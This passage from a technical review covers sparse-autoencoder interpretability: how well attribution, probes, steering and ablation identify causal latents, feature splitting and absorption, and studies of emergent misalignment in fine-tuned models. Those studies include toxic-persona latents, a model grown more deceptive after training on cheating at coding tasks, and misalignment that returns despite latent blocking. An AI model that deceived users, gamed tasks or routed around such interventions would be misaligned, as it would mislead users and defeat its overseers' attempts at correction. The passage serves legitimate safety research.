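In the third row, the probe is right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. The gradient is 1 at $x = 2$ but falls to 0 before $x$ reaches 0, so extrapolating from $x = 2$ overestimates the effect. Experiments are needed to determine whether attribution predicts the effect of a full ablation in a real model.

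### Predictions against measured effects

Guo and colleagues ran those experiments on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one sparse autoencoder for each. The eleven tasks include capitals, antonyms and subtraction, and none involves unsafe behaviour. The output is the log-probability of the right answer.

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the larger Gemma model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI, an observational method that tries to allow for dependence between latents, selected 39 latents. Ablating its first choice raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating its 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long. The gradient predicted both effects closely. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

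In a broader test, the researchers steered by a small amount on 380 combinations of latent and task with large probe slopes. Attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size in the median case. The probe slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large, depending on the model, and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. Attribution still did better than the probe slopes when the steering vector was as long as the latent's largest natural contribution. At five times that length, attribution was wrong by more than half its own size in roughly 40% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and on how the researchers had chosen the latents. Because strong steering is common in practice, the gradient is often a poor substitute for running the steering experiment.

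Ablating single latents gave a similar contrast. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%.

The 35% sign-match rate is below chance, but the probes are not systematically backwards, because a prediction of exactly zero also counts as a miss. These probes read only the last token of the prompt, so if a latent fires earlier but not at the last token, the probe predicts that ablating it will do nothing. In three of the four models, the probe predicted little or no effect for about 30% or more of the latents that had a clear attribution. Probes fitted to averages over all the tokens almost eliminated this problem, but they still overstated the effects and disagreed with attribution about the sign in 16% to 54% of cases. Reading only the last token therefore explains only part of the poor sign-matching.

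Guo and colleagues used each score to select sets of up to ten latents, then ablated the sets on prompts not used for selection. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out no difference. The comparison favoured attribution, because the researchers chose its sets to maximise an estimate of the same effect they later measured. Latents with large effects are also not always the ones an investigator is looking for. Ablating latents for the general topic of medicine might change an answer about ibuprofen a great deal without explaining why the answer was misleading.

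### Gradients without activity

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study, *Decodability is Not Causality*, that is closer to the problem of misleading advice. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly. They then ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each decoder direction aligns with a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and separately by the size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

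The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 latents (chance would give fewer than one), and their rank correlation over the whole dictionary was 0.10. The researchers then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, including activity | 17.6% |
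| High on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Size of the gradient | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction from the activation flipped 18.1%, so the best set of 16 latents had almost the same effect. The researchers found that set by training a mask to reproduce the probe's output from each latent's activation and its alignment with the probe. The two weak scores ignore how strongly a latent fires, so they can select latents that don't fire on any prompt. The 5.4% for gradients therefore doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, whose attribution score multiplies the gradient by the change the intervention makes, because Tiwari and colleagues did not test that product.

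As the researchers ablated more of the latents that ranked high on both lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 latents, then fell to 10% with 126. Both rankings use absolute values, so they mix latents that push towards "True" with latents that push towards "False". The last 30 mostly pushed the other way and cancelled much of the effect. An investigator who raises k to collect every piece of a split variable can also add latents that cancel the effect, so a set that seems to matter little may contain a smaller set that matters a lot.

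The flips did not make the model honest. On 800 statements, ablating 16 of the shared latents turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" only 4 times, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These latents affect the answer, but they seem to control a leaning towards "True" rather than the decision to deceive. The result comes from only one layer and one dictionary.

### Scores that agree with one another

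Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether a latent that several attribution methods rank highly is the right one. They used film reviews, GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 32,768 latents. SHAP, a method based on game theory, divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

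The researchers trained probes on the latents to classify reviews as positive or negative, and explained the probes' predictions with SHAP and two gradient methods. For the nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then steered with each of 116 latents and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The correlation between a latent's score and the size of its effect was at most 0.28, and no method's scores reliably predicted the effect's direction.

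Part of this gap comes from a mismatch that is unrelated to SHAP. The scores measure what matters to the probe, but the effects are measured on GPT-2, which may not use the same information. All three methods share this mismatch, so they could agree with one another and still be wrong. The study is therefore a reason for caution about drawing conclusions about a model from explanations of a probe. It is less relevant to attribution computed on the model's own output, as at OpenAI.

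Another of its results bears more directly on variables spread over many latents. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to change their sentiment in a known way, then checked whether the scores identified the latents whose activation had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed latent above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, it did so just 52% of the time, barely better than chance, although GPT-2's preference had moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents slightly, so no single one stands out. That would fit a variable split over many latents, but they did not test the explanation, for example by scoring groups of latents.

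### Latents that respond to a few words

To choose latents, many researchers collect texts with and without a behaviour and keep the latents that fire more on the texts with it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that this method selects for reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated worked solutions from ordinary web text. For each latent, they then inserted a few of the words that activate it most, such as "wait" or "let", into text that contained no reasoning.

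Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the inserted words. The researchers examined 248 of the rest with the help of a language model, which tried to make each latent fire on text that contained no reasoning and to stop it from firing by rewording real reasoning. None of the 248 met their definition of a reasoning latent.

They trace the pattern to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a reasoning text always contains a cue of strength 1, while the reasoning itself, whose total strength is also typically 1, is spread over 100 directions and differs from text to text. Each of those directions has a strength of about 0.1. With their loss and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.6$, the best code lowers every activation by 0.3 and sets it to zero if nothing is left. The cue's activation falls to 0.7. By their theorem, the latents for the other 100 directions together keep less than 0.3% of the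 squared strength they would have without the penalty. A contrast-based search will then find the cue, because the latents represent little else.

Ma and colleagues distinguish this effect from absorption, which requires a general variable and a more specific one. Absorption could still affect one of their tests, because a parent latent with gaps would fail to fire on some reworded texts even if it tracked reasoning elsewhere. But such a latent would not fire on text without reasoning, and the researchers also found latents that did.

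Their tests concern what makes a latent fire, so a latent that fails them has the wrong label but may still affect the output. The definition is also strict, and the researchers acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread across many latents. If misleading answers contain "perfectly safe" more often than sound ones, an investigator who compares latent activity between the two may select a latent that fires on that phrase.

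### Choosing latents by what they do

Another approach is to change each latent and keep those with a visible effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each latent an output score, which measures whether changing the latent promotes the words that its decoder direction should promote. Discarding latents with low output scores and steering with the rest produced more words related to the intended concept than discarding the same number at random. This held in the later layers of both Gemma models they tested.

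Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether interpretable latents are also good for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict where the latents fire from written descriptions, and steering by how well the latents introduced the described concept without spoiling the answer. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two autoencoders is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was clearest in autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token (L0) and disappeared in those with several hundred.

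These figures compare whole autoencoders, so an investigator can't use them directly to judge how far to trust the label of one latent. But they give little reason to think that adjusting a latent with a clear label is a good way to change the model's output.

The researchers then tried a score of their own. They amplify one latent, measure how much this changes the probabilities of the most likely next words, and keep the latents that cause the largest change in either direction. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the earlier version of the study, compares it with the output score on a steering scale that runs from 0 to 2:

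| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in next-word probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selection methods clearly help, although the scores remain low. The researchers also kept the best-performing group of latents for each autoencoder, which may account for some of the gain. More interpretable autoencoders did not gain more from selection (correlation −0.07).

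Wang, Hu and colleagues summarise this as a link between interpretability and steering that disappears for the most effective latents. However, they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, and an autoencoder that starts with a low score has more room to improve. Interpretable autoencoders may therefore still be somewhat better after selection.

Such scores identify latents that can change the output, whether or not they were active when the model gave a particular answer. The inactive outrage latent in the earlier hypothetical example could score highly on either measure.

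### How much is due to splitting and absorption?

Some of the failures described here can occur without feature splitting or absorption. Even in a perfect dictionary, a probe that reads only the last token would miss latents that fire on earlier tokens, and a latent for "wait" would look like a reasoning latent wherever the word and reasoning occur together.

In principle, the causes can be distinguished by their results. With confounding, a latent has a high observational score, but ablating it has no effect, either alone or together with similar latents. With splitting, ablating each latent has a small effect, but ablating the group has a large one. Errors from nonlinearity shrink as the intervention gets smaller, as Guo and colleagues found for attribution under steering. With absorption, a general latent activates on most prompts but not on a recognisable subset.

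None of these studies appears to have measured how much of the error comes from splitting or absorption. Guo and colleagues came closest by estimating all three terms of their decomposition. For the latents that FDFI selected, the median size of the curvature term under steering was 58% to 92% of the probe's slope, depending on the model, and the median size of the omitted-variable term was 41% to 59%. But the omitted-variable term includes all correlated activity, whether it comes from a split variable or from two topics that often occur together. In three of the four models, the largest share of the error under ablation (37% to 45%) came from the part of this term that belongs to tokens the probe does not read, which could be explained without splitting.

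*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) is the only one of these studies to build a selection method around splitting. It reports that, across several tasks, the top k latents by statistical score are not the best set for steering. It also finds that latents whose directions are similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and proposes adding them to the selection as likely pieces of a split variable. Adding them may improve steering, but that is weak evidence that splitting is why the top k latents fell short, because any two latents with nearly the same direction will steer alike, whether or not they are pieces of one variable.

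## If changing one latent changes the behaviour, has the cause been found?

Suppose an investigator adds a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, and the model starts telling users that ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. It is tempting to conclude that this latent caused the original misleading answer. But "caused" could stand for three different claims:

- Raising the latent produces the behaviour.
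- Removing the latent stops the behaviour.
- No other route to the behaviour remains.

The table uses two latents, A and B, to show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. The investigator raises A by steering on a prompt that the model normally answers well, and removes A by ablating it on a prompt where the model misbehaves.

| What happens in the model | Does raising A produce the behaviour? | Does removing A stop it? | Does another route remain? |
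|---|---|---|---|
| A causes it, and B plays no part | Yes | Yes | No |
| B causes it, and A is inactive but could cause it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both are active, and either is enough | Yes | No | Yes |
| A causes it, and B could take over later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both are active, and the behaviour needs both | No | Yes | No |

Raising A changes the behaviour in four of the five cases, including the one where A played no part in the original answer. Removing A is more informative, but it can't reveal a B that takes over only after more training, and self-repair can hide part of A's effect.

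### What a steering result supports

Steering tests a latent's decoder direction, so it can't separate latents that share a direction and has difficulty separating those with similar ones. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever its activation extends at least 4 along a unit direction $p$. Steering with a latent whose direction is exactly $p$ takes a strength of 4. A sibling whose direction has a cosine similarity of $r$ with $p$ takes $4/r$, which is 4.4 when $r$ is 0.9. An absorbing latent with the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, where $c$ is a unit direction orthogonal to $p$, takes 5.7. Researchers often tune the strength separately for each latent, so all three would pass the test.

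A steering test can also rule out the latent that was responsible. The latent for the word "short" supplied the letter S on that word, but its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for S. Using it to push the model equally far towards S would take more than eight times the strength needed with the S direction itself, and almost all of the push would be in other directions. The text would probably become incoherent before the push was strong enough. The general S latent would pass the same test easily, although it didn't fire on "short".

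Subtracting a direction is not the same as removing a latent either. Suppose the activation extends 4 along $p$, and two latents with that direction supply 2 each:

| Intervention | What is left along $p$ |
|---|---|
| Set one latent to zero | 2 |
| Set both latents to zero | 0 |
| Project $p$ out of the activation | 0 |
| Subtract $p$ at strength 6 | −2 |

Projection removes everything along the direction, whichever latent supplied it. Subtracting a fixed amount can push the model past neutral to the opposite side. This may stop the misbehaviour by outweighing its cause, even if the cause lies elsewhere.

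In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that the effect of intervening on a direction in Qwen2.5 models depended heavily on the type of intervention. They used no sparse autoencoder and computed the direction as the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. Adding it to another model with the same pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Projecting it out of a misaligned model reduced the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. But when they steered a model away from the direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. This happened with three training seeds, and steering along random directions caused no such rise.

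*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes projection from steering. Projection sets the activation's component along the direction to zero, and repeating it changes nothing. Steering away during training makes that component large and negative, and may lengthen the activation. The rise may have occurred because training adjusted the weights to counteract the steering. "We moved the model away from this direction" is too imprecise to support a causal claim, because it could describe either operation.

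### The toxic persona latent

The best case for a single latent comes from Wang and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment. They steered the original GPT-4o with the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning, starting at a strength of 0.4 times the typical activation size at the steered layer. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, leaving ten latents.

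The toxic persona latent was the strongest of the ten but ranked only tenth by activation. The others ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. The researchers would have found only one of these ten by taking the top ten latents in the ranking, and four by taking the top 100, so the steering step was essential.

Several kinds of evidence link the toxic persona latent to misaligned behaviour. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produces answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models makes them misbehave less. Its activation also distinguishes prompts that ask the model to adopt a transgressive character from ordinary requests. Finally, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the latent and measured its prediction loss on the answers in each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose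 on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by moving the model along this one direction, which would explain how narrow training produces a broad change.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the toxic persona direction contributes to emergent misalignment. They are less conclusive about the effect of removing the latent, because the researchers subtracted the direction at a chosen strength instead of setting the latent to zero. The suppression was also incomplete in some models. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the same work, reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but not after training on bad legal information. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because answers sometimes become incoherent or end abruptly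 at the strengths that produce misalignment.

The latent can also become more active without producing the behaviour that led the researchers to it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tasks. The toxic persona latent became more active, but the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The model did become more deceptive in other ways, such as confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent did not increase this kind of deception, but steering it with a latent for characters lying to each other did. That second latent may be the better lead for someone investigating a confident false answer about ibuprofen.

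### One split variable or several causes?

The ten latents might be pieces of one variable. Wang and colleagues found that the latents' decoder directions are much more similar to each other than those of random latents, though far from identical. The four latents related to sarcasm are the most similar. We would expect this if each direction were $p + c_i$, with a shared part $p$ for misalignment and a separate part $c_i$ for the style. But ten different variables that often occur together could also have similar directions.

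The effects of steering don't settle the question, because both explanations fit the finding that different latents cause different kinds of misbehaviour. An investigator could estimate what the decoder directions share, remove it from each and steer with what remains, much as Chanin and colleagues did with the direction for S. If the remainders no longer caused misalignment, that would favour the explanation that a single variable was split by style. The same doubt applies to the provocative latent, which ranked first for two kinds of misbehaviour.

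No single latent accounts for the misaligned models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues profiled the kinds of misbehaviour in each fine-tuned model, and none of these profiles matched the one produced by steering with any single latent. Training on obviously incorrect advice tended to activate latents for sarcasm. Training on subtly incorrect advice tended to activate a latent for understatement, whose direction promotes words such as "casually" and "harmless". A calm assurance that two drugs are safe together, for example, sounds more like understatement than malice. The researchers say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour.

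Some of the relevant latents become weaker after bad training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The latent that fell most fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the web documents that activate it most are clear, instructional explanations. Adding its direction to the misaligned models brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of them. Several others among the ten latents that best repaired the models relate to giving advice or answering questions.

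Many of these latents can repair a misaligned model, but subtracting them does little to misalign a good one. OpenAI therefore distinguishes persona latents, which drive misalignment, from assistant latents, which protect against it. The asymmetry has at least two possible explanations. The protective signal may be spread over several latents, so that the others still work when one is subtracted. Or a model that loses its usual manner may become odd rather than malicious. When the researchers subtracted the strongest assistant latent, GPT-5 described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which favours the second explanation, at least for that latent. Subtracting several assistant latents together would better test the first.

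Repairing the behaviour by restoring a lost latent doesn't prove that the loss was the original cause. Steering the model strongly towards helpful explanation could outweigh a toxic persona even if a loss of helpful explanation played no part in producing that persona. But a search that keeps only latents whose activation rises, or only latents that produce misbehaviour, would miss the assistant latents.

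*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* tested separately, in four open-weight models, whether changing a latent could produce misalignment and whether it could suppress it. Steering an otherwise aligned Gemma 3 27B with one latent for harmful jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers had produced them at most 35% of the time in any of the models. The size of a latent's effect under steering is therefore weak evidence of how much it contributed to misalignment after fine-tuning.

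The latents that best produced misalignment were not always good at suppressing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently repair models misaligned by medical, legal and security training. Another Gemma 2 latent, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced the misalignment rate to close to 1% in all three cases. The researchers suggest that suppression works best when a latent produces misalignment in the same way as the fine-tuning did.

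Only about 20% of the hand-picked latents produced misalignment at all when steered. Still, in three models, the highest misalignment rate each latent reached averaged between 2.2% and 4.6% for the hand-picked latents, compared with at most 0.2% for random latents from the same shortlist. So the effects of steering here don't come just from disturbing the model.

### Ablating one member of a family

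*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a more direct test of removal. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, then picked ten latents in each model that seemed relevant to misalignment. They set all ten to zero at a single layer and sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions. Misalignment fell significantly but did not disappear, and the answers stayed coherent. The researchers concluded that these latents "do not capture the full story". The remaining misalignment could come from other latents at that layer, the reconstruction error or other layers.

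If ablating ten latents doesn't remove the behaviour, ablating one may do very little. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies how Gemma 3 4B represents its usual assistant, the characters it plays and the characters in its stories. In a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had linked to it. The paper gives two reasons why ablating a single latent understates the role of its family. Sibling latents may carry the same variable, so the behaviour survives the loss of one of them. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, each with its own active latents, and recover from one token what the ablation removed at another.

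That check is suggestive, but a failed ablation can also mean that the latent never contributed much. Ablating the suspected family of latents together would help distinguish the two explanations.

Danilov and colleagues allowed for splitting when they chose latents. They assumed that a variable would typically be spread over about 2.5 latents, so each would fire on about $1/2.5 = 40\%$ of the relevant samples. They therefore kept latents that fired on at least 40% of samples at the tokens between two turns of a conversation, rather than only those that fired on nearly all samples. The 2.5 figure is a rough estimate based on other autoencoders, but a stricter threshold could have discarded all the latents for a split variable.

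The researchers then relied on steering, because steering along one direction can reveal an effect even when siblings are present. For the same reason, it can't show which sibling was responsible in the unsteered model. Random directions also often have a consistent effect. When the researchers steered with 50 of them at each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed the test for consistency. But some of the selected latents made role-played characters behave like the assistant, and none of the random directions did. Such a specific effect is therefore much better evidence than a consistent change of any kind.

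Two latents in the study seem to control whether the model speaks as an immersed character or as an assistant describing one. Subtracting both directions together had the strongest effect. The researchers warn against assuming that these latents are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour, or that they make up the whole mechanism.

### Blocking twenty latents during training

*BLOCK-EM* tests a group of latents by trying to stop misalignment from developing in the first place. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and a dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 20. The researchers first trained a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice, and then selected latents in three stages:

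1. They compared the original and misaligned models on the 44 prompts from Wang and colleagues, and kept the 250 latents whose activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most.
2. They steered with each of these latents at fixed strengths, pushing the original model towards misalignment and the misaligned model away from it. They shortlisted about 40 latents from each group.
3. They varied the strength for each latent on the shortlist, allowed at most 10% incoherent answers, and ranked the latents by how well they controlled misalignment.

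The 20 latents in the main experiments had to both produce and repair misalignment, and the final ranking was based on how well they repaired it. Ranking by the sum of the two effects gave similar results.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. Let $z_k$ be the activation of latent $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{base}$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. $K^+$ contains the selected latents that had risen with misalignment, and $K^-$ those that had fallen. The penalty is

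$$\mathcal{L}_{block} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^{base})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k^{base} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

and training minimises the usual fine-tuning loss plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{block}$. The penalty is zero unless a selected latent moves in the direction that accompanied misalignment. The model can still change everything else.

On 29 prompts not used in the selection, ordinary financial fine-tuning produced 40% misaligned answers. The rate was 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher value. The same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of training data. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, they reduced misalignment by an average of 93% over six domains, while incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. That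 task was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, so the models had learned the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment.

Several controls suggest that the choice of latents mattered. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 with the largest activation shifts helped, but much less than the full selection. The penalty was also less effective when the researchers shuffled which latents to hold down and which to hold up, or when they used only one of the two groups. Preventing misalignment seems to involve both restraining some latents and preserving others, which agrees with OpenAI's results on persona and assistant latents.

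Misalignment also fell as the researchers increased the set from 1 to 20 latents, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalising only the three latents that had taken the set from 10 to 13 had a weak effect, so the drop must depend on the combination. This resembles the constructed example in which any two of three latents are enough to produce an unsafe output, so removing one does not prevent it. Larger sets, of up to 100 latents, generally reduced misalignment further but also tended to interfere with the training task. Of the larger sets tested across all six domains, a set of 42 latents gave the best balance.

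These results give better evidence about removal than a steering experiment would give, because the penalty acts on the latents' measured activations and not just on their decoder directions. They support a causal role for the group, but don't show that each of the 20 latents is a separate cause or that the group covers every route to the behaviour.

### Why misalignment returned

The results above come from one pass through the training data. When the researchers trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. After two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, one model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. *BLOCK-EM* considers three explanations:

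- The selected latents changed their meaning during training, so the penalty no longer restrained the right thing.
- The model found other directions at or before layer 20 that the selected latents did not cover.
- The layers after 20, which the penalty does not affect, learned to restore the behaviour.

To check for a change of meaning, the researchers measured how well the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20. The reconstruction stayed accurate throughout, but this is weak evidence against a change of meaning, because a latent could take on a different role without making the reconstruction worse.

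The evidence about later layers is stronger. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier layers, so learning in the later layers is not necessary for it to return. In another test, they took the model in which misalignment had returned and, for every token it generated, replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation on the same text. They left the later layers unchanged. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers therefore could not produce the misbehaviour without some signal from layer 20.

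That leaves the possibility of other directions. The replacement test can't say which ones, because it swaps the whole activation, including the reconstruction error. So the researchers repeated their three-stage search on the model in which misalignment had returned, and found 20 latents that could still influence it. On a score that adds the misalignment a latent can produce to the misalignment it can repair, these averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. (The comparison is approximate, because the two sets had to repair different models.)

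Finally, they combined latents from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment stayed consistently lower than with the original 20 latents. This supports the view that the first set was incomplete, but the new set was also five times as large, and larger sets had generally worked better. Comparing it with 100 latents chosen without the second search would be a fairer test.

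### An old split or a new route?

The misalignment may have returned through sibling latents that were there from the start. If fine-tuning normally strengthens 30 related latents and the penalty restrains 20 of them, longer training can strengthen the other 10. That would mean the original search missed part of the cause. Alternatively, the model may have learned a new way to produce the misaligned behaviour because the penalty discouraged the usual one. In that case, the search may have found the whole cause of the misalignment in the first model, and the penalty then created another.

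*BLOCK-EM* does not settle this. The sharp drop at around 13 latents suggests that several latents already contributed to misalignment during ordinary fine-tuning. The new latents' score also depends partly on how well they can misalign the original model, so some of their directions could probably produce the behaviour before the penalised training began, but this doesn't show that they contributed to it during ordinary fine-tuning. A more direct test would be to take the model trained without a penalty, ablate the original 20 latents, and then ablate the new ones as well. If the second ablation reduced misalignment further, the new latents were already carrying part of it. If ablating them had no effect there but reduced misalignment in the model where it had returned, misalignment more likely returned by a new route.

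The signal missing from the chosen latents may not be in any latent. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that suppressed behaviour could return while the chosen latents were still suppressed, mostly through the reconstruction error.

A third possibility is that the model learned to use a gap like those that absorption creates. The blocking penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer training, which *BLOCK-EM* takes as a sign that the selected latents remained suppressed. But the penalty covers only the answers in the training data, so the latents could have been active on the test prompts. A latent can also be inactive while its variable is present. In the earlier example of absorption, the parent latent fires on $p$ but not on $p + c$. The penalty therefore rises if training adds $p$ alone but stays at zero if it adds $p + c$, even though later layers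 can still use all of $p$. This could make gradient descent more likely to find such combinations wherever the encoder allows them. The hypothesis is easy to test by measuring how far the activations extend along the blocked latents' decoder directions on the test prompts and comparing the result with how strongly those latents fire.

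## Can a better dictionary keep one variable in one latent?

Splitting and absorption lower the training loss, so longer training won't remove them. A fix has to change either the loss, so that splitting and absorption no longer lower it, or the autoencoder, so that it can no longer lower the loss in these ways. Researchers have tried both, and some of the measured improvements are large.

### Nested dictionaries

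In a Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, the latents have a fixed order. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that contains them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of chosen sizes, the reconstruction loss is

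$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

As before, a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents low.

The earlier example of absorption had a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$. If the parent's latent belongs to the small dictionary and the child's only to the large one, the small dictionary can reconstruct $p$ from the input $p + c$, which leaves a squared error of 1. Absorption requires the parent latent not to fire on this input, which raises that error by 1, to 2, but still lowers the L1 norm by 0.59. If the penalty applies only to the full dictionary, absorption therefore reduces the total loss only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.7. At that weight, a latent that should fire at 1 would fire at only 0.15.

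Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with a tree of parent and child variables. The parent latents of a standard autoencoder stopped firing when a child was present, while those of the Matryoshka autoencoder kept firing. They also tracked a latent for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In a standard dictionary of 300 latents, it fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". The corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 latents no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead.

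On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders show much less absorption than standard ones. In five training runs by Jin and colleagues, a Matryoshka autoencoder had an average absorption score of 0.036, against 0.191 for a standard batch TopK autoencoder, though its reconstructions changed the model's predictions slightly more than the standard one's did. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that absorption fell from 51% to 13% in a comparison that used a smaller dictionary and fewer active latents. But nesting doesn't always recover more of the variables. In the same paper's synthetic test with 24 variables, a standard autoencoder found all 24 and a Matryoshka one found only 19.

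### The same weights for encoder and decoder

Absorption also depends on a mismatch between the encoder and the decoder. In the earlier example, the parent latent has the encoder weights $p - c$ but the decoder direction $p$. An autoencoder with tied weights must use the same vector for both. A latent with the vector $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$ would still not activate on $p + c$, but on $p$ alone it would contribute only $(p - c)/2$, leaving a squared error of 0.5.

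On synthetic data with four variables, where a standard autoencoder showed absorption, one with tied weights learned a clean latent for each variable. It did the same with ten variables in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction was no longer exact. When directions overlap, a tied encoder can't subtract the overlap as a separate encoder can. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, each latent responds slightly to the other's variable, and a bias that suppresses this response also weakens the correct one. The error could be much larger in a language model, which may have far more variables than dimensions. These toy results are a good demonstration that absorption needs a separate encoder, but they don't establish that tied weights work on real activations.

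### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but shrinking the dictionary causes another kind of mixing. *Feature Hedging* explains that when a dictionary has too few latents for the variables in the data, latents can lower the reconstruction error by mixing correlated variables.

Suppose that $p$ occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with $c$ in 5%, and that the dictionary has only one latent. Its encoder and decoder share a unit direction $d$, and there are no biases. With $d = p$, the latent misses $c$ in 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. Now let $d = \cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$. The part of the squared length that the latent captures is, on average,

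$$0.2\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

This is largest when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or $\theta \approx 13°$. The best direction is therefore about $0.97p + 0.23c$, and the error falls to 0.038. When the researchers trained a single-latent autoencoder on data like this, it learned nearly the same mixture.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss that rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
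| Variables that have their own latent | Parent and child | Only one of the two |
| Parent's encoder | Subtracts the child | Adds some of the child |
| Parent's decoder | Unchanged | Adds some of the child |
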